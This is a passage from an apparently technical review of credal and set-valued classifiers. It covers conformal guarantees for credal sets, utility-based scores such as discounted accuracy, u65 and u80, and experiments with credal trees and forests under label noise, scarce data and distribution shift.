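On DMOZ the top class is right only 40% of the time, so reaching 90% coverage takes very large sets, which get almost no credit. On VOC 2006, by contrast, the conformal method at the 90% level had the same score under all four of the paper's scoring rules. These rules differ only in their credit for sets of two or more classes, so the method almost certainly never returned a correct set of that size. It also scored one point below the top class, so it sometimes returned no class when the top class was right. Since the classifier was already more than 90% accurate, the method could drop some labels and still meet its target. Users who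 care about set size as well as coverage may therefore prefer to maximise a score.

Credal sets from the IDM or from near-ignorance priors have no coverage guarantee. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) make this point about the credal versions of naive Bayes and decision trees in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*. If the true probability of A is one half and s = 2, the IDM interval contains it for 66% of random leaves with ten examples, but for only 8% of leaves with 1,000. The interval shrinks faster than the sampling error, as do the boxes of class means in discriminant analysis.

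### Adding a guarantee to credal sets

Javanmardi and colleagues use conformal prediction to build credal sets guaranteed to contain the true class distribution with a chosen probability, averaged over objects. The calibration examples need class distributions instead of single labels, for instance from many people labelling each example. The nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted and true distributions. The credal set for a new object contains every distribution within a threshold distance of the prediction, where the threshold is set from the calibration scores. In practice, a limited number of annotators gives only approximate distributions, which weakens the guarantee.

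In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of classes that has at least 90% probability under every distribution in a credal set. If A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1, the set of A and B is large enough, because C has at most 0.1. When the credal set contains the true distribution, this gives 90% coverage for each individual object, not just on average. The method may include a class at random to avoid sets that are larger than necessary. If the credal set contains only one distribution, which gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the method always includes the first class and adds the second half the time.

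They then applied the method to credal sets built from neural networks using Nguyen and colleagues' approach, before and after calibration. Calibration raises the required probability until at least 90% of objects should each reach 90% coverage.

| Dataset (classes) | Objects with 90% coverage, uncalibrated | After calibration | Average set size, uncalibrated | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
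| CIFAR-10 (10) | 52% | 90% | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs (3) | 61% | 91% | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| QualityMRI scans (2) | 33% | 94% | 1.36 | 1.93 |

The uncalibrated sets had an average coverage of 90% on CIFAR-10, but for almost half the images, coverage was below that image's target. The ensembles' credal sets were evidently too narrow, or in the wrong place, for many objects. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) criticises such sets for mainly measuring disagreement caused by random differences in training. Calibration fixed the coverage, but on the scans it did so by including both classes in nearly every set.

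It also needed the label distributions. With one ordinary label per calibration example, 52% of objects reached the target on CIFAR-10, 90% on ChaosNLI and 77% on QualityMRI. Starting instead from the conformal credal sets of 2024 can make the predicted sets of classes large. When those credal sets had to contain the true distribution for 90% of the CIFAR-10 images, the method returned an average of 6.6 of the ten classes, compared with 1.7 when the requirement was 80%. In *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test that can at least help to check credal sets that have no guarantee.

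Other researchers start with an ordinary conformal predictor and derive a credal set from it. For each class, the predictor calculates a p-value that measures how well the class fits the calibration data. After suitable scaling, the p-values act as upper probabilities and define a set of distributions. Two objects can have the same prediction set at the 90% level but very different p-values, and *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) reports that measures of the credal set can recover ranking information that is lost by only counting the classes in the prediction set. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that this credal set has a different meaning from one based on prior ignorance, even though the mathematical object is the same. The conformal set comes from how well each class fits the calibration data, whereas the IDM's set comes from not choosing a single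 prior.

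## How much credit a set-valued prediction should earn

Whether a credal classifier beats a precise one often depends on how much credit the score gives to a correct set, meaning one that contains the true class. If a correct single label earns 1 and a correct pair earns 0.5, the precise classifier nearly always wins. If the pair earns 0.8, the credal classifier usually wins. A formal argument supports giving 1/k to a correct set of k classes. There are good reasons to give more, but how much more depends on what the user can do with the set.

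### A betting argument for 1/k

Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derive discounted accuracy from a betting game. The classifiers are the bettors, and each object is a bet. A bookmaker called House pays 1 for a correct class and 0 for a wrong one, and accepts bets only on single classes. To work out what House should pay for a set, they make five assumptions:

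1. Bettors value rewards linearly, so a sure 0.5 is worth as much as an even chance of 1.
2. House values them linearly too.
3. A credal classifier that has to name one class would accept any class in its set and none outside it.
4. Every bet repeats for ever, so the classifier can pick from its set at random, with any probabilities.
5. House may assume any frequencies for the true class.

A set that misses the true class earns 0. For a set that contains it, the assumptions lead to a zero-sum game, in which House loses whatever the bettor gains. The bettor chooses the probability σ_i of naming class i, House chooses the frequency θ_i with which class i is the true one, and the bettor's average gain is

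Σ σ_i θ_i.

Suppose the set contains A and B. If the bettor names A 70% of the time, House can make B the true class every time, and the bettor gains only 0.3 on average. Naming each class half the time guarantees an average of 0.5, and no other strategy guarantees as much. For k classes the guaranteed average is 1/k, so House should pay 1/k for the set.

The fifth assumption makes this a harsh standard, since real class frequencies are not chosen to defeat the classifier. Discounted accuracy gives a set no more credit than a random choice from it would earn on average. Suppose a precise classifier's label always lies in the credal classifier's set. The two agree whenever the set has one member. When it has more, the credal classifier can score higher only if the precise one does worse than random choice within the set, which a classifier that has learned anything will seldom do. Zaffalon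 and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call discounted accuracy probably the most unfavourable reasonable way to evaluate credal classifiers.

Imprecise discriminant analysis is an example, because its sets always include the label that the precise version predicts. When a paper reports only u65 and u80, readers can still calculate discounted accuracy, which equals twice u65 minus u80 for every set size. If both scores come from the same predictions, imprecise LDA's small average lead over LDA on u65 becomes a deficit of about two points in discounted accuracy.

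### Risk aversion, u65 and u80

In an example from Zaffalon and colleagues, one physician always lists every possible disease and another names a disease at random. With n diseases, both have a discounted accuracy of 1/n on average, although only the first admits to knowing nothing.

To reward this honesty, they add a user who dislikes variable results. The user's utility u is a concave function of discounted accuracy, so a sure 0.5 is worth more than an even chance of 1. Expected utility is then approximately

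u(mean) + ½ u″(mean) × variance,

where u″, the second derivative, is negative. The physician who lists everything earns exactly 1/n each time, with no variance, and is therefore preferable to the one who guesses.

If a credal and a precise classifier have equal discounted accuracy, every risk-averse user should prefer the credal one. Suppose the precise classifier is right on 80% of cases, while the credal one gives the correct label on 70%, a pair containing the correct label on 20%, and a wrong label on 10%. Both have a discounted accuracy of 0.80, but the credal classifier scores 0.83 under u65. If two credal classifiers have equal discounted accuracy on a two-class problem, a risk-averse user should prefer the one that abstains more. This doesn't always hold with three classes, because a pair that omits the correct label counts as an abstention but scores zero.

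The theory does not determine how risk-averse a user should be. Zaffalon and colleagues suggest that a correct pair, meaning two labels that include the true one, could reasonably earn between 0.6 and 0.8, and they use 0.65 in their experiments. A user who values a correct pair at 0.65 is indifferent between it and a single label that has a 65% chance of being right. They support their suggestion with F1, a score from information retrieval that gives a correct pair 2/3.

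u65 and u80 are quadratic curves that give 0 for an error, 1 for a single correct label, and 0.65 or 0.80 for a pair that includes the correct label. With a quadratic curve, the credit chosen for pairs determines the credit for every larger set. An exponential curve through the same three points would give a set of three that includes the correct label 0.48 instead of 0.47 for u65, and 0.64 instead of 0.60 for u80.

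If a set is certain to contain the true class, returning it scores higher on average than returning a single label only when that label's probability of being correct is below the set's credit in the table.

| Classes in the set | Discounted accuracy | u65 | F1 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 18% | 21% |

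If the set contains the true class only 90% of the time, the break-even accuracy falls by a tenth, so under u65 a pair scores higher on average than a single label only when the label is right less than 58.5% of the time. Expanding a pair to a set of three that is certain to contain the true class raises the average score when the pair contains it less than 72% of the time under u65, or 75% under u80.

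### One prediction or many

A patient cares about one diagnosis, but someone who makes many trades a day cares about the day's total. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore compare a random classifier with one that always returns every class over the next m predictions, applying the utility to the total reward. With a logarithmic utility, log(1 + x), and n classes, the second classifier's advantage is proportional to

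m/(m/n + 1)².

The advantage grows until m equals n. It then falls towards zero because lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out over a long series. For two classes, the advantage is about 0.06 for one or two predictions, 0.02 for 20 and 0.005 for 100.

They find the same pattern for an exponential utility, 1 − exp(−ax), but only when the advantage is measured in units of utility. This utility levels off as the total grows, so any two large totals have nearly the same utility. The advantage can also be measured against the sure reward the user would accept in place of each random guess. With a = 1 and two classes, that reward is 0.38 of a correct prediction, whether there is one guess or a thousand. Predicting both classes earns a sure 0.5, so it keeps its whole advantage. The advantage does shrink for users who care less about a given risk as their total rises, as with a logarithmic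 utility.

For such users, risk aversion is a weak reason to sum u65 over thousands of cases unless each case belongs to a different person. The cost of follow-up is a better reason because it does not average out. Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on explaining cautious forests that resolving an undecided case usually takes further analysis by an expert. If that analysis costs 35% as much as an error, a correct pair is worth 0.65 however many cases there are. But if the expert needs no more time for three classes than for two, a correct set of three should also earn 0.65, not the 0.47 that u65 gives it.

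### Naive Bayes against the naive credal classifier

Zaffalon and colleagues tested their score on artificial problems with two equally common classes and ten yes-or-no features. They drew 80 sets of probabilities and, for each set, trained naive Bayes and the credal classifier 50 times on 25, 50 and 100 examples. Naive Bayes had the higher discounted accuracy at every size, while the credal classifier did slightly better on u65.

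With 25 training examples, the credal classifier returned both classes for about 20% of cases, and naive Bayes was right on 64% of those. With 100 examples the figures were 4% and 54%, so the undecided cases became harder but much rarer. If the two classifiers agreed on all the other cases, the credal one gained about 0.2 points at u65 with 25 examples and 0.4 with 100. With a credit of 0.80, the gains would have been 3.2 and 1.0 points. Whether the advantage grows or shrinks with more data therefore depends on the credit chosen.

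They also used a dataset of 3,200 chess endgames with 36 features and two classes. The first three columns below are theirs. The other columns give the credal classifier's lead over naive Bayes in percentage points, again assuming that the two agree wherever the credal classifier returns one class.

| Training examples | Cases left undecided | Naive Bayes accuracy on them | Lead if a pair earns 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
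|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 59% | −8.8 | +1.0 | +5.9 | +20.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 65% | −13.5 | −4.5 | 0.0 | +13.5 |
| 15 | 75% | 60% | −7.5 | 0.0 | +3.8 | +15.0 |
| 20 | 71% | 64% | −9.9 | −2.8 | +0.7 | +11.4 |
| 30 | 59% | 64% | −8.3 | −2.4 | +0.6 | +9.4 |
| 50 | 40% | 62% | −4.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +7.2 |
| 100 | 22% | 60% | −2.2 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| 150 | 15% | 59% | −1.4 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +3.2 |

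Naive Bayes scores higher than the credal classifier in every row when the credit is 0.50, and lower when it is 0.80. Zaffalon and colleagues note that a credit of 0.60 would slightly favour naive Bayes, and conclude that one must elicit the user's utility carefully. In the row for ten examples, the credal classifier leads by 13.5 points at 0.80 but leaves nine cases in ten undecided, so it helps only a user who has some other way to decide them.

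The exact credit matters less when the precise classifier does very badly on the undecided cases. In Corani and Antonucci's experiments, the precise ensemble was right on only about half of the prior-dependent cases, and the credal version scored higher under both u65 and u80. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) also reports that credal model averaging scored higher than Bayesian model averaging under both measures.

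### A forest ranking that reverses

The ranking of cautious forests also depends on the score. On the vowel data, minimum-vote-against scores 0.950 at u65, against 0.944 for the voting rule of Zhang and colleagues, but at u80 it scores 0.950 against 0.963. The two rules tie when a correct pair earns about 0.70, and few users could confidently choose between that value and 0.65 or 0.75.

Neither difference is larger than one standard deviation across the ten folds, so the reversal may be partly noise. Comparing the two rules fold by fold could reveal a smaller, consistent difference, but the paper gives only averages. The overall pattern is clearer, since minimum-vote-against leads on all three datasets in the experiment under discounted accuracy (calculated from the other two scores) and trails on all three under u80.

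### A score that gives nothing for full abstention

Moral-García and colleagues object that discounted accuracy gives 1/K to a classifier that always returns all K classes, although it is uninformative. MIC gives it 0. (Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, so that a perfect classifier would get the lowest possible score, but their results match the corrected version.)

MIC gives 0 for predicting the full set of classes, which is also the average score for random guessing. With two classes, it gives log 2 for a correct label, 0 for the pair and −log 2 for an error. This is discounted accuracy on a different scale, so the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order.

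The two scores diverge as the number of classes grows, in a way that favours small sets. MIC rewards a set for the share of classes it rules out, and a pair rules out a far larger share of 48 classes than of three. The break-even accuracy for a correct pair therefore rises with the number of classes.

| Classes in the problem | Break-even accuracy for a pair under MIC |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 58% |
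| 11 | 74% |
| 26 | 80% |
| 48 | 82% |

For a problem with dozens of classes, MIC therefore rewards pairs about as much as u80 does. On the vowel data, with 11 classes, the voting rule scores slightly higher on MIC, at about 2.28 against 2.27 when calculated from the paper's averages. But MIC's scale may not suit every user. A doctor choosing between two treatments may not care whether the classifier started with three diagnoses or 48.

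### Letting the user set the tolerance

*Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification* (Ma and Denœux, 2019) makes the user's tolerance of imprecision an explicit parameter, γ. The method also allows some errors to be less serious than others. A set's reward is a weighted average of the rewards its classes would earn if predicted alone, with weights assigned by rank from the highest reward to the lowest. In a set of two classes, the higher reward gets weight γ and the lower gets 1 − γ. For example, if the true class is A, and predicting A alone earns 1 while predicting B alone earns 0.2, then at γ = 0.8 the set {A, B} earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

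At γ = 0.5 the weights are equal, and with 0/1 rewards the result is discounted accuracy. At γ = 1 every set that contains the true class earns full credit. For sets of three or more classes, γ fixes only how strongly the weights favour the best class, so Ma and Denœux choose the weights with the highest entropy among those consistent with γ. With 0/1 rewards and γ = 0.8, a correct pair earns 0.80, as under u80, but a correct set of three earns 0.68, compared with 0.60 under u80.

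They use this score to compare two kinds of rule for choosing a set, both applied to a neural network that outputs belief functions. Dominance rules such as maximality drop any class that another class beats, and do not depend on γ. Set-choosing rules pick the set with the best expected score, so they become more cautious as γ rises. The table shows one rule of each kind on a three-class dataset of 625 examples. The set-choosing rule in the table maximises the guaranteed score, as the cautious forests of Zhang, Quost and Masson do.

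| Tolerance γ | Set-choosing rule, score | Single labels | Maximality, score | Single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.919 | 100% | 0.919 | 97% |
| 0.6 | 0.918 | 89% | 0.919 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.906 | 80% | 0.919 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 0.904 | 70% | 0.919 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.934 | 57% | 0.919 | 97% |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0% | 0.919 | 97% |

At γ = 1 the set-choosing rule returns all three classes for every object and gets a perfect score. More surprisingly, at 0.7 and 0.8 it scores lower than maximality, even though it is designed to maximise that score. The network probably underestimated how often its most probable class was right, so the rule replaced too many correct labels with sets. The rule's focus on the worst case doesn't explain the result, since an optimistic version did no better.

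In another experiment, Ma and Denœux trained on 600 examples from three Gaussian classes and added noise to the test features, with the tolerance γ set to 0.8. All scores fell at first, but under heavy noise the scores of the cautious rules levelled off or even rose slightly, while the two rules that still mostly returned single labels did worst. Ma and Denœux recommend cautious rules for highly uncertain settings. But at this tolerance a classifier that always returns all three classes scores about 0.7 however noisy the measurements are, so the levelling off partly reflects the credit given for returning every class.

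Someone still has to choose γ, or the credit for a pair. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, write that there was no practical way to find this value, and propose asking the user. Their scoring formula includes discounted accuracy, u65 and u80 as special cases, and allows a pair to earn anything from 0.5 to 1. The procedure first shows the user the results of two classifiers that would tie at 0.80 if a pair earned 0.75. One gives a correct label for 80% of the cases, and the other gives a correct label for 65% and a correct pair for 20%. If the user prefers the second, they value a pair at more than 0.75, and the next comparison tests the middle of the remaining range. Five answers narrow the range to less than 0.02.

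In tests on tabular and image data, the procedure converged on a target value after a few cases. Lopes de Souza and colleagues give reasons to doubt its assumption that only the size of a correct set matters. When the true class is "car", a user may prefer a list of three vehicles to a list of one car and one animal, although the second is shorter. A user may also prefer a wrong set to a wrong label, because the set at least indicates that the prediction is unreliable. Discounted accuracy, u65, u80 and MIC treat these two errors alike.

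Choosing how much credit to give is harder when some errors are worse than others. In 2012 Corani and Antonucci still described comparing single labels with sets in this case as an open problem. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, extend the family that contains u65 and u80 to cover it. Their example is a drone that checks farms for plant diseases, where a wrong diagnosis still has some value if it brings the right expert. As with u65 and u80, finding the best set takes little computation and requires only one probability distribution.

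*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) scores the credal set itself instead of the classes predicted from it. The score for each object is the distance from the true answer to the nearest corner of the set, plus λ times the set's generalised Hartley measure. Lower scores are better, and the user again chooses the trade-off, here by setting λ. The uniform distribution over K classes scores log K, and the set of all distributions scores λ log K. The two are equal at λ = 1, just as discounted accuracy gives random guessing and full abstention the same score. A smaller λ favours the set of all distributions, which expresses complete ignorance, over the uniform distribution.

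### Reporting more than one number

Researchers can avoid choosing a credit by reporting the figures needed to calculate a score under any credit. Corani and Zaffalon, for example, reported the accuracy of naive Bayes separately for the cases that the credal classifier decided and those it left open. The chess table above required only these accuracies, the share of undecided cases, the sizes of the sets and how often they contained the true class. With these figures, readers can apply whatever credit suits them.

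Another option is to plot single-label accuracy against determinacy. At equal determinacy, the classifier with the higher single-label accuracy is better at choosing which cases to leave undecided. If one classifier decides more cases and the other is more accurate on those it decides, the plot shows the trade-off but not which classifier is better. The plot also doesn't show what the sets contain. On the spectrometer data, interval averaging and the voting rule have similar single-label accuracy, but one method's sets average nearly ten classes and the other's average two.

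### Tuning on the score used for judging

The choice of score can affect a classifier before it is tested. In their forest comparison, Zhang and colleagues tuned s on u65 for all four rules, but only their own two new rules also used the u65 discount to choose sets. The comparison at u65 therefore favours the new rules, yet they still did not lead on vowel. At u80, all four rules used an s tuned for u65, and the new rules also used the u65 discount. Their lead at u80 might change if both s and the discount were set for u80.

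Tuning a classifier on the score used to evaluate it is reasonable if that score reflects what the user values, the test data are not used for tuning, and every method is tuned equally. Researchers often violate the last condition by tuning the credal classifier but not the precise one.

Tuning also changes what the credal set means. In the IDM, s controls how cautiously the classifier learns from counts, and Zhang and colleagues still call its choice an open issue. If validation picks the s that scores highest under u65, a user who switches to u80 may get a different s, and therefore a different credal set from the same data. Defenders of credal classifiers criticise the smoothed precise rule for the same problem, because its prior has to change with the reward for abstaining. A credal classifier avoids this criticism only if its user fixes s before choosing the score.

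## Few, mislabelled or shifted data, and the width of the set

Most experiments so far used ordinary benchmark data, on which credal methods gain little. Their supporters recommend them mainly when training examples are few, labels are wrong, or new objects come from a different source than the training data (distribution shift). Credal split rules improve random forests trained on mislabelled data by up to four percentage points. Robustness values rank predictions slightly better than standard uncertainty scores when data are scarce and corrupted. The evidence that abstaining protects against shift is weaker, because part of the apparent benefit comes from the score. How wide the set should be is also unclear, since most credal sets shrink as data accumulate, even if the data are misleading.

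### Test classes that move together

Carranza-Alarcón tested imprecise QDA on artificial data with three classes, using 10, 25 and 50 training samples. In the test data, each class mean μ_k moved towards the average of the three means, μ_G, to a new position

(1 − ε)μ_k + εμ_G.

At ε = 0 the data are unchanged, and at ε = 1 all three classes have the same mean. With more training samples, the u65 and u80 scores of the imprecise classifier approached the accuracy of the precise one. Carranza-Alarcón concludes that, with few training samples, the imprecise classifier is "quite robust" to the change in the data.

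The scores at ε = 1 show a problem with this conclusion. If the three classes are equally common and differ only in their means, the measurements contain no information about the class, and any single label is right a third of the time, which gives a score of 0.33. A pair contains the true class two thirds of the time, so even a random pair scores 0.43 under u65 and 0.53 under u80. Returning all three classes scores 0.47 and 0.60. So a classifier that abstains scores higher than a precise one, whatever its reason for abstaining.

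The earlier one-feature example, with sample means of −1 and 1 and c = 2, shows how much of the robustness is real. Suppose the sample means equal the true ones, and the test means then move towards 0. The third and fourth columns of the table describe the imprecise classifier with four training examples per class, which returns both classes when the feature is between −0.5 and 0.5. The last column gives the score of a precise classifier that returns both classes when doing so has the higher expected u80, here when the feature is between −0.69 and 0.69.

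| Test means | Accuracy of ordinary LDA | Both classes returned | Single-label accuracy | Imprecise LDA, 4 examples, u80 | Imprecise LDA, 40 examples, u80 | Precise set rule, u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 84% | 24% | 91% | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 69% | 34% | 76% | 0.773 | 0.702 | 0.792 |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 38% | 50% | 0.615 | 0.512 | 0.654 |

The imprecise classifier abstains more after the shift only because more objects fall into its abstention zone, which the training data had already fixed. When the classes overlap completely, it still gives a single label to 62% of the objects, and half of those labels are wrong. With 40 examples per class, the zone is so narrow that it abstains on only 4% of objects.

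The precise set rule scores higher than imprecise LDA in every row under u80. Under u65 its zone is narrower, and the imprecise classifier with four examples scores slightly higher once the classes have moved, at 0.56 against 0.54 when they overlap completely. The imprecise QDA experiment compared it only with a classifier that had to return one label, so it could not show whether the difference came from the credal set or from the freedom to abstain.

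*Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* compares credal classifiers with two precise methods that can abstain, partial abstention and rejection thresholds. It reports that the credal classifiers coped better when the amount of training data was reduced. This is better evidence for credal sets when data are scarce, although it concerns multi-label problems and does not test data shift.

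### Robustness values when training data are scarce or corrupted

Robustness values do not assume any particular amount of shift. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) tested whether this makes them a better guide to reliability than standard uncertainty scores when training data are few or shifted. They used artificial data with three classes and four features, and trained naive Bayes on 25, 50 or 100 examples. To create shift, they replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the training distribution with a random one. For each combination, they drew ten random distributions and ten training sets from each, then ranked the predictions for 1,000 test objects.

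The uncertainty scores became worse at identifying reliable predictions as the training sets shrank and the shift grew. The robustness values stayed fairly good at this and became considerably worse only with 25 examples and the largest shift. They also varied less from one training set to another. Local robustness was slightly better for small training sets without shift, and global robustness was better when the data were both scarce and shifted.

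The advantage is smaller on real data. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared the scores on 14 UCI problems, first with the normal training data and then with only 50 training examples and 20% of the feature values replaced at random. The test data were not corrupted. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for naive Bayes, averaged over the paper's results for the 14 problems.

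| Score | Normal training data | 50 examples, 20% of values corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Posterior probability of predicted class | 0.893 | 0.829 |
| Total entropy from ensemble | 0.896 | 0.834 |
| Epistemic part of ensemble entropy | 0.880 | 0.827 |

With normal data, local robustness is about one point behind the total entropy of an ensemble, but with scarce and corrupted data it is almost one point ahead and has the best result on 9 of the 14 problems, up from 6. Global robustness, which did well on the artificial data, is the worst score in both columns, mainly because of the heart-scan data with 22 features.

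The table does not show whether scarcity or corruption causes the reversal. Detavernier and De Bock present separate results for one problem, on students' grades in Portuguese, where the gap widened more with corruption than with smaller training sets. The type of corruption also matters. If a feature has two possible values and one of them occurs in 85% of the objects in a class, corrupting 20% of the feature's values reduces that share to 71%. The feature becomes less informative but still indicates the same class. At a new hospital, a feature could instead become common in a different class, and this test provides little evidence about that case.

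The tests with scarce or corrupted data used only naive Bayes. In their other 2026 paper, Detavernier and De Bock leave two tests under noise or shift to future work: one of their total variation and chi-squared versions, and one of combining robustness with an uncertainty score, which they have tried only on ordinary data. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) extends robustness values to any classifier that outputs class probabilities, including an ordinary random forest. It uses these values to choose which of several classifiers should predict each object's class, and notes that how well robustness scores perform relative to uncertainty scores depends on the context.

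### Forests trained on wrong labels

The best evidence for credal methods on bad data comes from forests that return a single label, so it does not depend on the choice of score. Abellán and colleagues randomly changed a fixed share of the training labels in their 100 datasets to other classes and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 0% wrong labels | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
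|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagged C4.5 trees | 82.84 | 82.15 | 81.02 | 77.82 | 72.76 |
| Bagged credal trees | 82.34 | 81.81 | 81.23 | 77.81 | 73.98 |
| Random forest | 84.01 | 82.95 | 81.86 | 77.76 | 72.60 |
| Credal Random Forest | 84.89 | 84.04 | 83.10 | 79.58 | 74.64 |
| Random Credal Random Forest | 84.98 | 84.35 | 83.73 | 80.93 | 76.71 |

The Credal Random Forest's lead over the ordinary forest grows from 0.9 points on the original data to 2.0 with 30% wrong labels, and the Random Credal Random Forest's lead grows from 1.0 to 4.1. The best forest still loses eight points of accuracy, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes overfitting to wrong labels as "solved". But the ordinary forest loses more than eleven points and falls slightly behind bagged C4.5.

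An ordinary unpruned tree does badly on mislabelled data because it keeps splitting until it has separated the mislabelled examples from the rest. Suppose a node holds 20 examples of class A, one of which has the wrong label B, and a test divides them into branches of 10:0 and 9:1. The ordinary information gain is 0.052 bits, so the tree splits and will probably continue in the second branch. The imprecise gain at s = 1 is −0.108, so a credal tree does not make this split. It would still split on a feature that isolates the mislabelled example perfectly, since the gain is then 0.13 at s = 1 and 0.05 even at s = 4.

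Mantas and Abellán explain the benefit differently. Wrong labels move the observed class distribution away from the clean one, and they argue that a large enough credal set is more likely to contain the clean distribution, or at least to bring the chosen distribution closer to it. A calculation casts doubt on this. If 90% of the examples in a node truly belong to A and a fifth of the labels are reversed, about 74% will have the label A. The IDM interval for A reaches 0.9 only if s is at least 1.6 times the number of examples in the node, or 160 for a node of 100. The split rule also picks the distribution in the set with the highest entropy, which moves the estimate further towards an even split and away from the clean distribution. The gain therefore more likely comes from stopping the tree before it fits the errors.

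If so, other ways to limit tree growth might work as well. The forest experiment does not test this, because all its trees are unpruned. The comparison between C4.5 and Credal-C4.5 is more informative, since both prune their trees. With 30% wrong labels, accuracy was 76.7% for Credal-C4.5 at s = 1 and 74.1% for C4.5, so pruning evidently does not give all the benefit of the credal rule, at least with C4.5's standard settings.

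All these experiments used random errors, which are easier to handle than systematic ones. If one laboratory always records a particular disease as another, the wrong labels will be consistent and may fill whole leaves. The class counts in those leaves will look like strong evidence, and neither the credal split rule nor a wide interval at the leaf can reveal the mistake.

### Reversed labels on the yeast data

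Carranza-Alarcón also tested whether abstention helps when labels are wrong, using the yeast dataset of 2,417 examples, each with 103 features and 14 yes-or-no labels. After reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels, Carranza-Alarcón compared naive Bayes with naive credal classifiers at three levels of imprecision. The two measures were the share of all labels that each classifier predicted and the share of those predictions that were wrong.

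More imprecision limited the rise in errors but left more labels undecided. Any classifier that skips its hardest cases should make fewer errors, so a fair test would compare the credal classifiers with a precise one that leaves the same number of labels undecided. The presentation does not include that comparison.

Label noise makes the credal classifier abstain more often by moving its probability intervals towards one half, not by widening them. Suppose 90 of 100 similar examples are labelled "yes". With s = 2, the probability of "yes" lies between 0.88 and 0.90. If 40% of the labels are reversed, about 58 examples will be labelled "yes", and the interval becomes 0.57 to 0.59. It is just as wide as before, and the classifier still predicts "yes". The classifier abstains only when the interval includes one half, as it does at 0.49 to 0.51 when half the labels are reversed. The same noise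 would also make a precise classifier with a reject option abstain more often.

### What s, c and the contamination level control

The three kinds of credal set in these experiments each have a setting that controls their width.

| Setting | What it controls | Effect of more data on the set |
|---|---|---|
| s, in the IDM | Number of unseen observations added to the class counts | Width s/(N + s) shrinks towards 0 |
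| c, in imprecise discriminant analysis | How far the prior can move each class mean | Half-width c/n shrinks towards 0 |
| Contamination level ε | Share of the learned distribution that another distribution can replace | None |

The usual values of s are 1 and 2. Abellán and colleagues write that Walley preferred 1 but made no decisive recommendation. Another reason credal trees use s = 1 is that the distribution with the highest entropy is easiest to calculate when s is at most 1. Neither argument involves the quality of the labels, which the experiments suggest matters a great deal.

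Mantas and Abellán tried five values of s in C4.5 on 50 datasets, where s = 0 is ordinary C4.5. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the average rank in brackets. Lower ranks are better.

| s | 0% wrong labels | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **82.62** (2.95) | 81.77 (3.17) | 80.77 (3.79) | 74.14 (4.04) |
| 0.25 | 82.54 (**2.83**) | 81.92 (**2.78**) | 81.06 (3.40) | 75.27 (3.47) |
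| 0.5 | 82.50 (3.08) | 81.92 (3.00) | 81.16 (2.94) | 75.85 (2.97) |
| 0.75 | 82.49 (2.89) | **81.98** (3.06) | **81.30** (2.44) | 76.22 (2.57) |
| 1 | 82.35 (3.25) | 81.90 (2.99) | 81.27 (**2.43**) | **76.65** (**1.95**) |

The best value of s rises with the share of wrong labels, but the choice of s makes a significant difference only at 10% and 30% wrong labels. Because s = 0.25 ranks well on the original data, Mantas and Abellán infer that those datasets already contain a few errors. This inference is weak because the differences on the original data are not significant and ordinary C4.5 has the highest average accuracy there.

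With 30% wrong labels, the best value of s is also the largest tested, so a larger one might have done better. This is supported by later experiments by Abellán and colleagues, which used single unpruned trees with random feature selection and raised s to 4.

| s | 0% wrong labels | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.75 | 70.62 | 58.24 |
| 1 | 78.10 | 73.74 | 61.39 |
| 1.5 | **78.16** | 74.89 | 63.29 |
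| 2 | 78.09 | 75.23 | 65.12 |
| 3 | 77.75 | 75.41 | 67.09 |
| 4 | 77.67 | **75.56** | **67.94** |

Raising s from 1 to 4 lowers accuracy by half a point on the original data but raises it by 6.5 points when 30% of the labels are wrong. A user who suspects many errors but does not know how many therefore has good reason to choose a large s for a single tree. The Random Credal Random Forest avoids this choice by drawing s at random, and its higher average s may explain much of its lead over the Credal Random Forest when many labels are wrong.

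In these results, s is part of the split rule. In the leaves of a cautious tree, s instead controls when the tree abstains, and the value that gives the most accurate tree on mislabelled data may not give sensible abstentions.

### Choosing the width by validation

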